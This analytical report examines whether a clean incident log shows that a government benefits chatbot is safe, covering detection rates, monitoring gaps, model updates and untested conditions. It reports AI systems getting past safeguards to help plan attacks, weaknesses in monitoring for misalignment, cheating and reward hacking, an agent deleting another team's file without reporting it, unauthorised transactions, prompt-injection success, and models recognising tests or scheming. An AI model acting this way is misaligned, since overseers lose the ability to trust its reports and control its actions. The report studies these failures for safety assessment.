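The agency's target of 15 clean months assumes that every major incident would reach its log. If some would not, an empty log could mean either that no major incidents happened or that nobody recorded the ones that did. The detection rate, d, is the share of major incidents that someone notices and records.

### From a harmful event to an entry in the log

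Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a claimant that they don't qualify for a benefit, and months later they lose their home. This will reach the log only if someone notices that the answer was wrong, connects it to the eviction, and reports it to the agency, and the agency then accepts the report as a major incident.

Any of these steps can fail. For example, the Philadelphia police had little chance to notice the false tip from an Anthropic model because it ended up as spam and never reached the investigation, according to the company's account in Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026).

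People can also see the harm but blame the wrong cause. Bajaj gives the example of Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting software, whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran branches. The Post Office trusted the software's figures, so the fault stayed hidden for years.

Staff who do suspect the chatbot need a way to report it. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where clinicians use AI chatbots, found that the department had no reporting mechanism specific to AI, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). Even when staff do make a report, it may not reach the incident log, for instance if a manager files the eviction as a housing complaint.

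The log can miss most major incidents even when each step in reporting loses fewer than half, because the fractions that get through multiply. If people notice 60% of major incidents, link 60% of those to the chatbot, and report 70% of those they link, and the agency accepts 80% of the reports, then d is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 20%.

### Correcting the exposure

If the chatbot's failure probability is p, incidents enter the log at a rate of p × d per conversation. A clean log of n conversations therefore limits only that product:

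p × d ≤ 3/n, so p ≤ 3/(n × d)

To show that p is below a given limit, the agency needs 1/d times as much clean use as it would with perfect detection.

| Detection rate | Clean conversations needed for a limit of 1 in 100,000 | Time at 20,000 a month | Upper limit on p after the agency's six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300,000 | 15 months | 1 in 40,000 |
| 80% | 375,000 | 19 months | 1 in 32,000 |
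| 50% | 600,000 | 30 months | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1,500,000 | 75 months | 1 in 8,000 |
| 5% | 6,000,000 | 25 years | 1 in 2,000 |

If each major incident had a 20% chance of being detected, a chatbot that caused five in the six months would still have a 33% chance of an empty log.

A single figure for d can hide errors that are almost never reported. Claimants usually complain when a payment stops, but people whom the chatbot has wrongly discouraged from applying rarely do. If the detection rate for those cases is close to zero, waiting longer for reports won't help, and the agency needs another way to look for them.

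### Public incident databases

An organisation that doubts its own log might turn to public records of what has gone wrong elsewhere. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, which is run by a non-profit group. Editors then decide whether the report describes a new incident or one already listed. The OECD's monitor automatically searches news articles from around the world, picks out those that describe AI incidents or hazards, and groups the ones about the same event.

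Bajaj says the AI Incident Database has over 600 incidents, but that figure is too low, because the database's numbering passed 1,000 in 2025. The OECD's monitor lists thousands of events. The difference is little evidence of how dangerous AI is, because the database depends on people to submit and edit reports, while the OECD's monitor gathers articles automatically and includes hazards that have harmed nobody.

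Both collections depend mainly on the press, so their counts reflect press attention as well as harm. A chatbot may cost a claimant six weeks' income without appearing in any article, while one that insults a celebrity may appear in a hundred. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, the count can rise without the systems getting worse. Companies add little to what journalists find. Researchers who examined 30 leading AI bots found that companies had released details of known security incidents for only five, according to The Star's *Most AI chatbots have murky safety provisions, researchers find* (2026).

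Like the companies' case reports, the databases leave out the amount of use, so they cannot give a failure rate. If the number of incidents doubled in a year in which use tripled, the rate per conversation would have fallen by a third. The agency could still use the databases as lists of what can go wrong when it writes its definition of an incident or its test cases.

Mandatory confidential reporting avoids some of these faults. In aviation, EU law requires pilots, air traffic controllers and engineers to report certain kinds of safety event, normally within 72 hours, and limits how those reports can be used to punish them. This reporting doesn't depend on press interest, and the authorities also know how many flights took place, so they can calculate rates of reported events.

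California's AI law creates a similar duty but sets a far higher threshold, and its reports don't have to include how much the system was used. Even a well-designed reporting duty covers only events that somebody has noticed. Because reports are confidential, customers can't look up a supplier's reports before they buy.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Large AI developers monitor their systems more closely than most operators do, but outside reviewers have doubts about even their monitoring. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. It rated that risk as low, up from very low in February.

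The research group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

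A person can consistently believe that a risk is low while doubting that the monitoring would reveal a high one, as long as the belief rests on evidence other than the monitoring. Here that evidence is what the models cannot yet do, and it will weaken as they improve.

ai.rud.is (2026), a personal blog, summarises how the monitoring works. About half of the text that Anthropic's agents process passes through an automated monitor at some point. A further stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. If misbehaviour were spread evenly over the text, this monitor could detect at most about half of it, before counting anything that the software or the researchers overlooked. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

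A monitor can also be off without anyone realising. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. During that period, the absence of filter alarms was no evidence about the chats.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their METR review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, though the reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their agreement that the risk is low therefore only modestly supports the company's rating. Their criticism is more persuasive because Anthropic could have blocked it.

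### Covert tests of four chatbots

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the four chatbots in spring 2026 without the developers' knowledge. Investigators posed as users planning an attack. They gave two chatbots a mass-casualty scenario and the other two a scenario in which an attack on the electrical grid causes economic damage.

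MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that safeguards activated on all four platforms, but GAO investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. The GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable. It did not identify which chatbot produced which results.

The companies' reactions matter as much as the chatbots' answers to a customer who relies on a provider to notice misuse. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake. So only one of the four companies took a step that clearly looks like detection, although the others may have flagged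 the conversations internally.

Four tests are too few to estimate a detection rate. Even if they were a random sample, one detection in four would be compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 80%. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance, that the tests covered only one point in time, and that they did not support comparisons between platforms. The GAO also had no control group using ordinary internet searches, so the tests don't show how much the chatbots added. It told Anthropic that such a comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit.

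All four companies replied that their products had improved since the tests. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as accepting that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. However, the company said it could not verify the findings. Google pointed out that the GAO had tested earlier models.

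OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. It also reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. This is some evidence that the newer model is harder to misuse, but the test did not show whether OpenAI would notice when the model doesn't refuse.

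SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it moderates accounts differently and that the paid US accounts the GAO used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. If so, a detection rate measured on one kind of account may not apply to another. An agency that uses a business account should ask its provider what monitoring covers that account.

### Reading a random sample of conversations

The agency can estimate its detection rate by having people look for failures without consulting the log. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the 120,000 conversations, chosen at random. At three minutes each, this takes 150 hours. They will almost certainly find no major incident, because a chatbot at the agency's limit would produce an average of 0.03 major incidents in a sample of that size. But they can find smaller errors, such as wrong deadlines, and check how many of those are in the log.

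If the reviewers find 30 errors that staff should have logged, and the log contains 6 of them, the estimated detection rate is 20%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%. The agency would need between three and sixteen years of use with no logged incidents, instead of 15 months.

People may report serious errors at a different rate from small ones. A claimant who loses their home is more likely to complain than one who waits an extra week, but a caller who dies after taking the wrong dose can't complain. Transcripts also don't show what happened after the conversation. To find out, the agency would have to phone some of the claimants or compare the chatbot's answers with later decisions and appeals.

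When incidents are too rare for sampling to catch, software can search every saved conversation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how such a search can fail. In July 2026, the company used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

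Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four again is reassuring, but a search that detected only 47% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The people who designed the search also knew beforehand what those cases looked like.

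### Planting known failures

The agency can get larger numbers by creating the failures itself. Someone outside the monitoring team writes conversations in which the chatbot gives dangerous advice, mixes them into the material that software and reviewers check, and counts how many they catch. If they catch 14 out of 14, the agency can be 95% confident that they would catch at least 80% of similar cases. It should keep a separate list of the planted conversations so that no official acts on them and nobody later mistakes them for real incidents.

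These results cover only the steps the planted cases pass through. A fake transcript in a reviewer's queue tests the reviewer, but doesn't show whether a real claimant would have complained or the helpline would have passed the complaint on. To test the helpline, staff can phone in invented complaints and see which reach the log. The tests should be unannounced, as the GAO's were, because people who expect a test read more carefully. Planted failures also need to be as subtle as real ones, or the estimate will be too high.

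### Comparing two reporting channels

Capture–recapture, a method biologists developed to count wild animals, uses the overlap between two independent searches to estimate how much both missed. The agency has no recorded major incidents to compare, so it would have to use less serious errors here too.

Suppose claimants' complaints reveal 24 errors over six months, and a separate check of case files reveals 20. Eight errors appear in both lists. Complaints therefore revealed 8 of the 20 errors found in the files, or 40%. If they revealed the same share of all errors, the 24 complaints represent 40% of the total, which must be about 60:

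N = (24 × 20) / 8 = 60

The two channels found 36 different errors (24 + 20 − 8), so together they caught about 60% of the errors and missed about 24. These estimates are very uncertain. With an adjustment for small samples, the estimated total is 57 errors, with an approximate 95% interval from the 36 already found to about 79.

The calculation assumes that errors found by one channel are no more likely than other errors to be found by the second. But blatant errors tend to show up in both, which makes the overlap too large, the estimated total too small and the estimated detection rate too high. Another 60 errors that neither channel could reveal would not change the agency's three numbers or its answer. Bajaj calls a failure structurally invisible when none of the available signals can reveal it, and recommends a different kind of measurement for such cases. To find people wrongly discouraged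 from applying, the agency could contact a random sample of users and have an expert assess whether they qualify.

Because these methods tend to overestimate detection, the agency should plan with a figure near the low end of its range. It can also improve its checks. Raising the detection rate from 20% to 80% would shorten the clean period it needs from 75 months to 19. If the agency has kept its transcripts, it can apply the better checks to the six months it already has.

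## What remains of a record after an update

Even with perfect detection, the agency needs 15 months without an incident, and its chatbot will probably change in that time. At the average rate Chauvin and colleagues found on live services, the chance of at least one change in 15 months is about two in three, not counting the agency's own edits to the system prompt. If the chatbot changed every month and each change reset the count to zero, no record would exceed 20,000 conversations. The lowest upper limit the rule of three could then give is about 1 in 6,700, fifteen times the rate the agency will accept.

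Continuing the same record through every change causes the opposite problem. A record covering all ten releases behind DeepSeek's alias would be long, but most of it would describe models the agency no longer uses.

### Proven in use

Engineers call a system "proven in use" when they trust it because it has behaved well in service. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets strict conditions for this argument. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, explain that the past operation must come from an identical system under identical conditions of use, so good behaviour by a slightly different version, or in a slightly different setting, doesn't count at all.

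Under the rule, nobody has to judge whether a change matters, so a manager who wants to keep a long record can't argue that the latest update was trivial. But the rule is almost impossible to satisfy for a hosted chatbot, because the agency can't confirm that the system its provider serves today is identical to last month's, even if nobody has announced a change.

Salako and colleagues think one could reasonably call it too harsh to discard a system's record after a change. They accept that past and future use no longer come from the same random process, so a formula like the rule of three doesn't apply to the two together. But the old record is still relevant, because small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do. It is hard to work out how much less relevant the record has become. Discarding it does the most damage when the reliability target is very strict, because evidence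 is already scarce.

IEC 61508 also gives little help in judging how much a record proves. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the standard sets levels of failure probability without any guidance on how confident an assessor should be that a system has reached one.

### Confidence in improvement

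As an alternative to the strict rule, Salako and colleagues let the old record count if there is good reason to believe that the new version is no worse. They call the strength of this belief confidence in improvement. It is the probability φ that the new version's failure probability is no higher than the old one's:

φ = Pr[p_new ≤ p_old]

Despite the name, the new version doesn't have to be better. It can fail in some cases the old version handled correctly, as long as it doesn't fail more often overall. The same definition covers an unchanged system that moves to a new setting.

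They give six examples of evidence that could support a high φ. In one, a developer builds a replacement to the same specification using better methods and checks. This is a reason to expect better products in general, but any particular replacement could still turn out unusually poor. A similar argument applies to an off-the-shelf product that has worked well elsewhere and is moving to a setting with fewer of the inputs that tend to cause trouble.

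A developer may instead have removed known defects and left the rest of the system unchanged. Fixes sometimes introduce new faults, so φ should reflect how often similar fixes have made a system worse.

The argument is stronger when the developer adds a safeguard. If a new monitor can stop a dangerous action but never cause one, the new system can fail only on requests where the old one failed too. Its failure probability therefore can't be higher than the old system's, whatever that was. Some doubt remains, because added safety components have occasionally made systems less reliable.

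The last two examples involve testing under harsher conditions than normal service. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1 in 20,000 hard conversations and 1 in 1,000,000 easy ones. It will fail in about 1 in 39,000 conversations in a pilot where half are hard, but only about 1 in 169,000 in a service where a tenth are hard, so a clean pilot is conservative evidence about the service. If testers know which requests are harder for this system, its failure rate will be higher in the pilot than in service, but if they are only guessing from experience with earlier software, this holds only on average. The agency can't use this argument for its own plan, because it wants to move from easy work to hard work.

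### How much the old record helps

Suppose that the old version has handled n conversations without a major incident and the new one has handled m. The agency wants to know how confident it can be that the new version's failure probability is below its limit, p. It also needs a prior confidence θ that each version achieves a much lower failure rate g, the rate its developers aimed for. When φ is greater than θ, and perfection is at least conceivable, the worst-case confidence is

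confidence = a / (a + b + c)

where

- a = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − g)^(n+m), for the case in which both versions achieve the goal
- b = (1 − φ)(1 − p)^m, for the case in which the old version was practically perfect but the new one just misses the limit
- c = (φ − θ)(1 − p)^(n+m), for the case in which both versions just miss the limit.

A longer clean record for the old version makes c smaller, because a version that missed the limit would probably have had an incident by now. It doesn't change b, because a practically perfect old version would also have had a clean record. Once φ is no higher than θ, c disappears, so there is no bad case left for the old record to rule out.

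Salako and colleagues apply this to a company that is 90% confident that its self-driving cars cause at most one fatal event per 10 billion miles. The company wants 95% confidence in a much weaker claim, at most one per 100 million miles. Using only the new version's record, it would need 75.5 million clean miles. If it is 95% confident that the new version is no worse, an old record of 460 million miles helps most, reducing the requirement to about 17 million new miles. If it is only 80% confident of this, the old record doesn't reduce the requirement.

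The agency's limit is 1,000 times looser than the car company's. If it is 90% confident that each version of its chatbot causes at most one major incident in 10 million conversations, its six clean months on the old version have this effect:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | New clean conversations needed for 95% confidence | Time at 20,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Old record ignored | 75,500 | 3.8 months |
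| 80% or 90% | 89,000 | 4.4 months |
| 95% | 39,000 | 2 months |
| 97% | 12,000 | 18 days |
| 99% | None | None |

Raising φ from 80% to 90% saves the agency no time, while raising it from 95% to 99% saves two months, so the value of the old record isn't proportional to φ. At the lower values of φ, the requirement is even higher than if the agency had ignored the old record. This is because the method allows for the possibility that the new version is good only if the old one was terrible, and the clean record has ruled out a terrible old version.

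All these figures are far below the 300,000 conversations that the rule of three requires. Most of the reduction comes from assuming 90% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, which the agency would struggle to justify for a language model. The table is therefore more useful for comparing levels of φ than for setting a date.

An extremely long old record can count against the new version. With 10 billion clean miles on the old version and φ at 95%, the car company would need about 112 million clean miles on the new one. A practically perfect old version explains such a long record better than one that merely achieved the goal, so in the worst case the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is inadequate. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this combination, since experience doesn't usually support it. But nothing in the assessor's stated beliefs excludes it,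 so they recommend checking whether the evidence justifies a further assumption that would rule it out.

The method only partly solves the problem of frequent updates. If the agency's chatbot changed every month, each version could draw on only 20,000 clean conversations from the one before. With φ at 95%, it would need about 72,000 of its own, and the next update would arrive long before that. Using the records of earlier versions doesn't help much, because each update adds doubt. After two updates, each with φ at 95%, the agency can count on only 90% confidence that the latest version is no worse than the original, which is too low for the original's record to help.

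### Whether "no worse" can be justified for a language model

In ordinary software, a programmer who corrects one function can often show which other parts of the program use it. A language model isn't divided this way, because the same weights produce every answer. Further training for one purpose can therefore change the model's behaviour elsewhere. When OpenAI trained for one optional personality, for example, goblin metaphors spread to ordinary answers.

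More serious habits can spread as well. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes experiments with 8,993 tasks on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Training on cheating that did only minor harm led to a large increase in cheating beyond those tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misalignment.

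A developer can also improve one behaviour at another's expense. *Google新AI安全報告* (莊, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on Google's own automated safety tests, by 4.1% for text prompts and 9.6% for image prompts. Google blamed part of the decline on false alarms, but acknowledged that the model sometimes produced prohibited content when explicitly asked. It also described a tension between following instructions and following safety policy. An agency might well have chosen the newer model because it follows instructions better.

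Greater capability does not show that a new model will behave better. CyberScoop reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat. They attribute the tendency to how developers train and align each model. If they are right, the agency needs evidence about the particular update and cannot rely on the model being newer.

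Regression tests supply some of that evidence, but mostly about common errors. If an update raised the rate of major incidents tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 conversations to 1 in 10,000, the agency's 2,000 test requests would still have an 82% chance of producing none. To infer from such a test that major incidents have not become more common, the agency has to assume that serious failures rise and fall with minor ones. That is plausible for some faults, such as misreading dates, but less plausible for an agent that starts taking actions nobody authorised.

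An assessor can also use the provider's history to estimate the probability that an update is no worse than the version it replaces. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a supplier's past successes, that probability reaches 95% after 18 updates in a row that were demonstrably no worse. Several documented updates from large providers were declines, so 95% looks too high for new weights in general. An assessor could more easily defend it for a filter that can only block answers, or for a narrow change in software that the agency controls.

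### Different models from one developer

One model's record is not a reliable guide to another's, even when the same company made both. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

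In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion. A benefits agent with the same habit might close difficult cases to shorten a queue. Six months without an incident with Gemini 4 Neon would be little reason to trust Gemini 3.8 Flash with that queue, even though Google develops both.

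A shared generation isn't enough to apply one model's record to another either. Gray Swan measured 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, more than twice the figure for Gemini 4 Neon. Small differences on this test mean little because the uncertainty is wide. For example, the interval around the 4.1% result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But a gap of 55 percentage points is too large for that kind of uncertainty to explain.

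Customers don't always choose when to switch models. An agency that had specified gemini-3.7-flash by name would have been using gemini-3.8-flash from October 2026, and it could not have learned from its old record how often the new model cheats.

Sometimes the later model does better. Faisal gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5, more than three times the rate for Opus 5.5. Results also depend on the behaviour tested. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that two other Gemini 4 models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, with attacks succeeding 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% against Carbon. The agency should therefore estimate φ separately for each kind of failure that could cause a major incident.

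### Change plans agreed in advance

Medical-device makers face a similar problem when they want to improve AI software that a regulator has already reviewed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

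The exemption covers only what the plan describes, so it isn't general permission to update. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* reports that in a 2024 draft on devices of all kinds, the FDA recommended that a plan include only a limited number of changes. *Indeterminate Change* argues that the draft was too strict in places. It objects to an example involving hospital alarms for irregular heartbeats, in which the FDA considered a change unsuitable for a plan even though the change seemed unlikely to introduce a new risk.

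The agency could write a similar plan for its chatbot. The plan might require a new snapshot to pass the regression gate and staff to check all its answers for the first month. It would also state which results would make the agency return to the old version. Someone outside the project should approve the plan, as the FDA does for devices.

The plan should also state how much of the old record will still count after each kind of change. Salako and colleagues warn that it is an "unethical and dangerous practice" for an assessor to compare several ways of expressing the evidence and pick the most favourable. An agency that chose φ after an update, with a deadline approaching, would be tempted to do much the same.

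Unlike a device maker, the agency also has to deal with silent updates, which no plan can approve in advance. When monitoring reveals a change with no known cause, the agency should apply the strictest treatment that any likely cause would require.

After an update, the agency can also rely less on the chatbot until the new record is longer. British nuclear experts did something comparable in the early 1990s with the protection software for the Sizewell B reactor. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported it. According to Bishop and colleagues, a review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler hardware backup. Extensive testing later supported the weaker claim.

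For the agency, the backup could be an official who checks every sensitive answer. If officials catch nine in ten dangerous answers, the chatbot can draft one in every 10,000 conversations and the service will still meet the limit of one major incident in 100,000. By the rule of three, the agency could show that the chatbot stays within that rate with 30,000 conversations in which it drafts no dangerous answers, which would take six weeks. The agency would also have to measure what share of dangerous answers the officials catch, for instance by planting some.

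### Keep, discount or restart

The table suggests how the agency could treat its record after each kind of change. Keeping the record means continuing the count and noting the date of the change. Discounting it means counting the old conversations only through a value of φ that the agency can defend. Restarting means setting the count for the new version to zero, but the agency should save the old record, because it becomes useful again if the agency returns to the old version.

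| Change | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Restart | Further training can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, and regression tests are too small to compare rare failures. |
| System prompt | Discount, or restart if the chatbot's tasks change | The weights stay the same and the agency can read exactly what changed in its own prompt, but one sentence can affect many answers. |
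| Filter added | Keep, if the filter can only block answers and sends the user to a person | The new system can then give a dangerous answer only where the old one would have given it too. A filter that leaves an urgent question unanswered can cause harm of its own. |
| Filter removed or loosened | Restart, unless the agency saved the answers that the filter blocked | The filter may be the reason the record was clean. With the blocked answers, reviewers can count how many would have caused a major incident. |
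| Numerical precision | Discount | The model has had no new training, but rounding its weights differently can slightly alter any answer. |
| Tools | Restart for tasks that use a new tool, and discount for the rest | A chatbot that could not make payments had no chance to make a wrong one. The description of a new tool also becomes part of the text the model reads, so other answers may change. |

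## Failures the record has had no chance to show

Even if nothing in the chatbot changes, its record covers only the conditions in which people have used it. The agency's 120,000 conversations came from people who asked routine questions, had little reason to trick the chatbot, and lost little if an answer was poor. If the agency lets the same chatbot stop payments, the tasks will be different, mistakes will do more harm, and some people will have a reason to make it fail.

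### Waymo's freeway rides

Waymo's robotaxis have one of the longest safety records of any AI system. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the cars' crash rate per million miles was also falling.

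Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026, and that another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles the next day. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

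The ban is consistent with the crash figures. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on city streets. The count of injury crashes also excludes cases where a car enters a closed work zone without hitting anyone.

When Waymo's freeway service began, Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quoted the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that "the edge cases are different" on freeways. One of Waymo's engineering directors mentioned construction and police activity, the two things that caused trouble a year later.

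Similar failures had happened earlier. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, and in June it reported more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its cars returned to freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*). The California DMV told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite the corrections Waymo had made after May (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

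The agency should therefore count sensitive conversations separately from routine ones. Suppose they make up 2% of its traffic, and one in 1,000 of them leads to a major incident. Those incidents occur in only one in 50,000 conversations overall, and that average hides how dangerous the chatbot is for the people a failure would hurt most.

### From answering questions to taking actions

Giving a chatbot tools creates new ways for it to fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated email, browsing, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions that make mistakes more likely. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0%, and GPT-6 Astra did so at a rate of 6.8%. When OpenAI gave the models a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%.

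The same policy did not reduce GPT-6 Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. An agency can't assume that a rule that prevents wrong payments will also protect claimants' files. All these rates come from deliberately difficult tasks, so the rates in ordinary service should be much lower.

Omissions from the instructions also matter. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking problems in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. A chatbot that only answers questions doesn't need to be told which files it may change. When the agency adds tools, it will have to write such limits for the first time, and the old record can't show whether the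 agency has forgotten one.

### People who adapt

The 3/n rule assumes that future conversations will resemble past ones. People who want a chatbot to fail break that assumption, because they can change their wording after each refusal and reuse whatever works. The GAO's investigators, for example, got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tested.

A high success rate against single attacks can be misleading. In OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 19% over 100 attempts and 88% over 1,000. Attempts that build on earlier ones could succeed more often.

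Gray Swan tested repeated attacks, with up to 15 attempts per scenario. They succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra, the newer model, is harder to attack, but even 8.5% would be far too high for a chatbot that could pay a fraudster.

Tests with a fixed list of attacks also lose value as models change. OpenAI built one such list from prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, which it says partly explains why those models score worse on it. Attackers who study the new model will look for different weaknesses. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it hadn't used in training, to test how well the new model resists unfamiliar attacks.

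The agency's record provides little evidence of how the chatbot would handle attacks, since few people would bother to attack a service that gives out opening hours. Once the chatbot can move money, it may attract attackers who never appeared in the first 120,000 conversations.

### Models that recognise tests

Tests can simulate dangerous situations that haven't come up in deployment, but a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and usually measure it by checking whether the model mentions being tested in the reasoning it writes before answering.

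OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by Zvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In tests by the safety lab Apollo Research, the older model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that, given this and its limited testing time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

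OpenAI's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't establish that the model behaves worse when it believes a situation is real. Zvi suspects that the model underperformed on some biology knowledge tests because it recognized that it was being tested. That is possible, but the outside evaluators used different tests and got mixed results, so differences between the tests might also explain the scores.

Experiments on earlier models give better evidence that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as lying or withholding information, and the rate of these actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the model's reasoning, and decreased when they added such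 thoughts. Part of the improvement may therefore have been limited to situations that looked like tests.

Anthropic suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to fake or suspicious content. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misbehaviour increased in some cases, but that the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Awareness of being tested explained some, but not all, of its good results.

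A model could also mistake real work for a test and be careless with real claimants. The AI Security Institute notes that, in some real security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their assigned task.

Some models also reason about how they will be graded, rewarded or monitored, which researchers call metagaming. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did this slightly more often as training went on, though the increase varied between datasets. The company warns that when a model reasons this way, its good behaviour may not reflect true alignment. But such reasoning counts as metagaming whether or not the model acts on it, so the increase alone doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed.

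Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, see a chance to study this kind of reasoning directly in current models. For now, a record of real use has one advantage over most tests, because the model rarely treats real use as a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that GPT-5.2 expressed awareness of an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real ChatGPT samples. The rate was 26.8% in tests for scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda.

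### Low stakes and high stakes

A drawback of real use is that most of it is routine. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 5% chance that its chatbot would behave well in routine work but badly when much more was at stake. Such a chatbot would produce the same six clean months as one that always behaves well, so by Bayes' rule the clean months leave the probability at 5%. Six more years of routine work wouldn't change it either.

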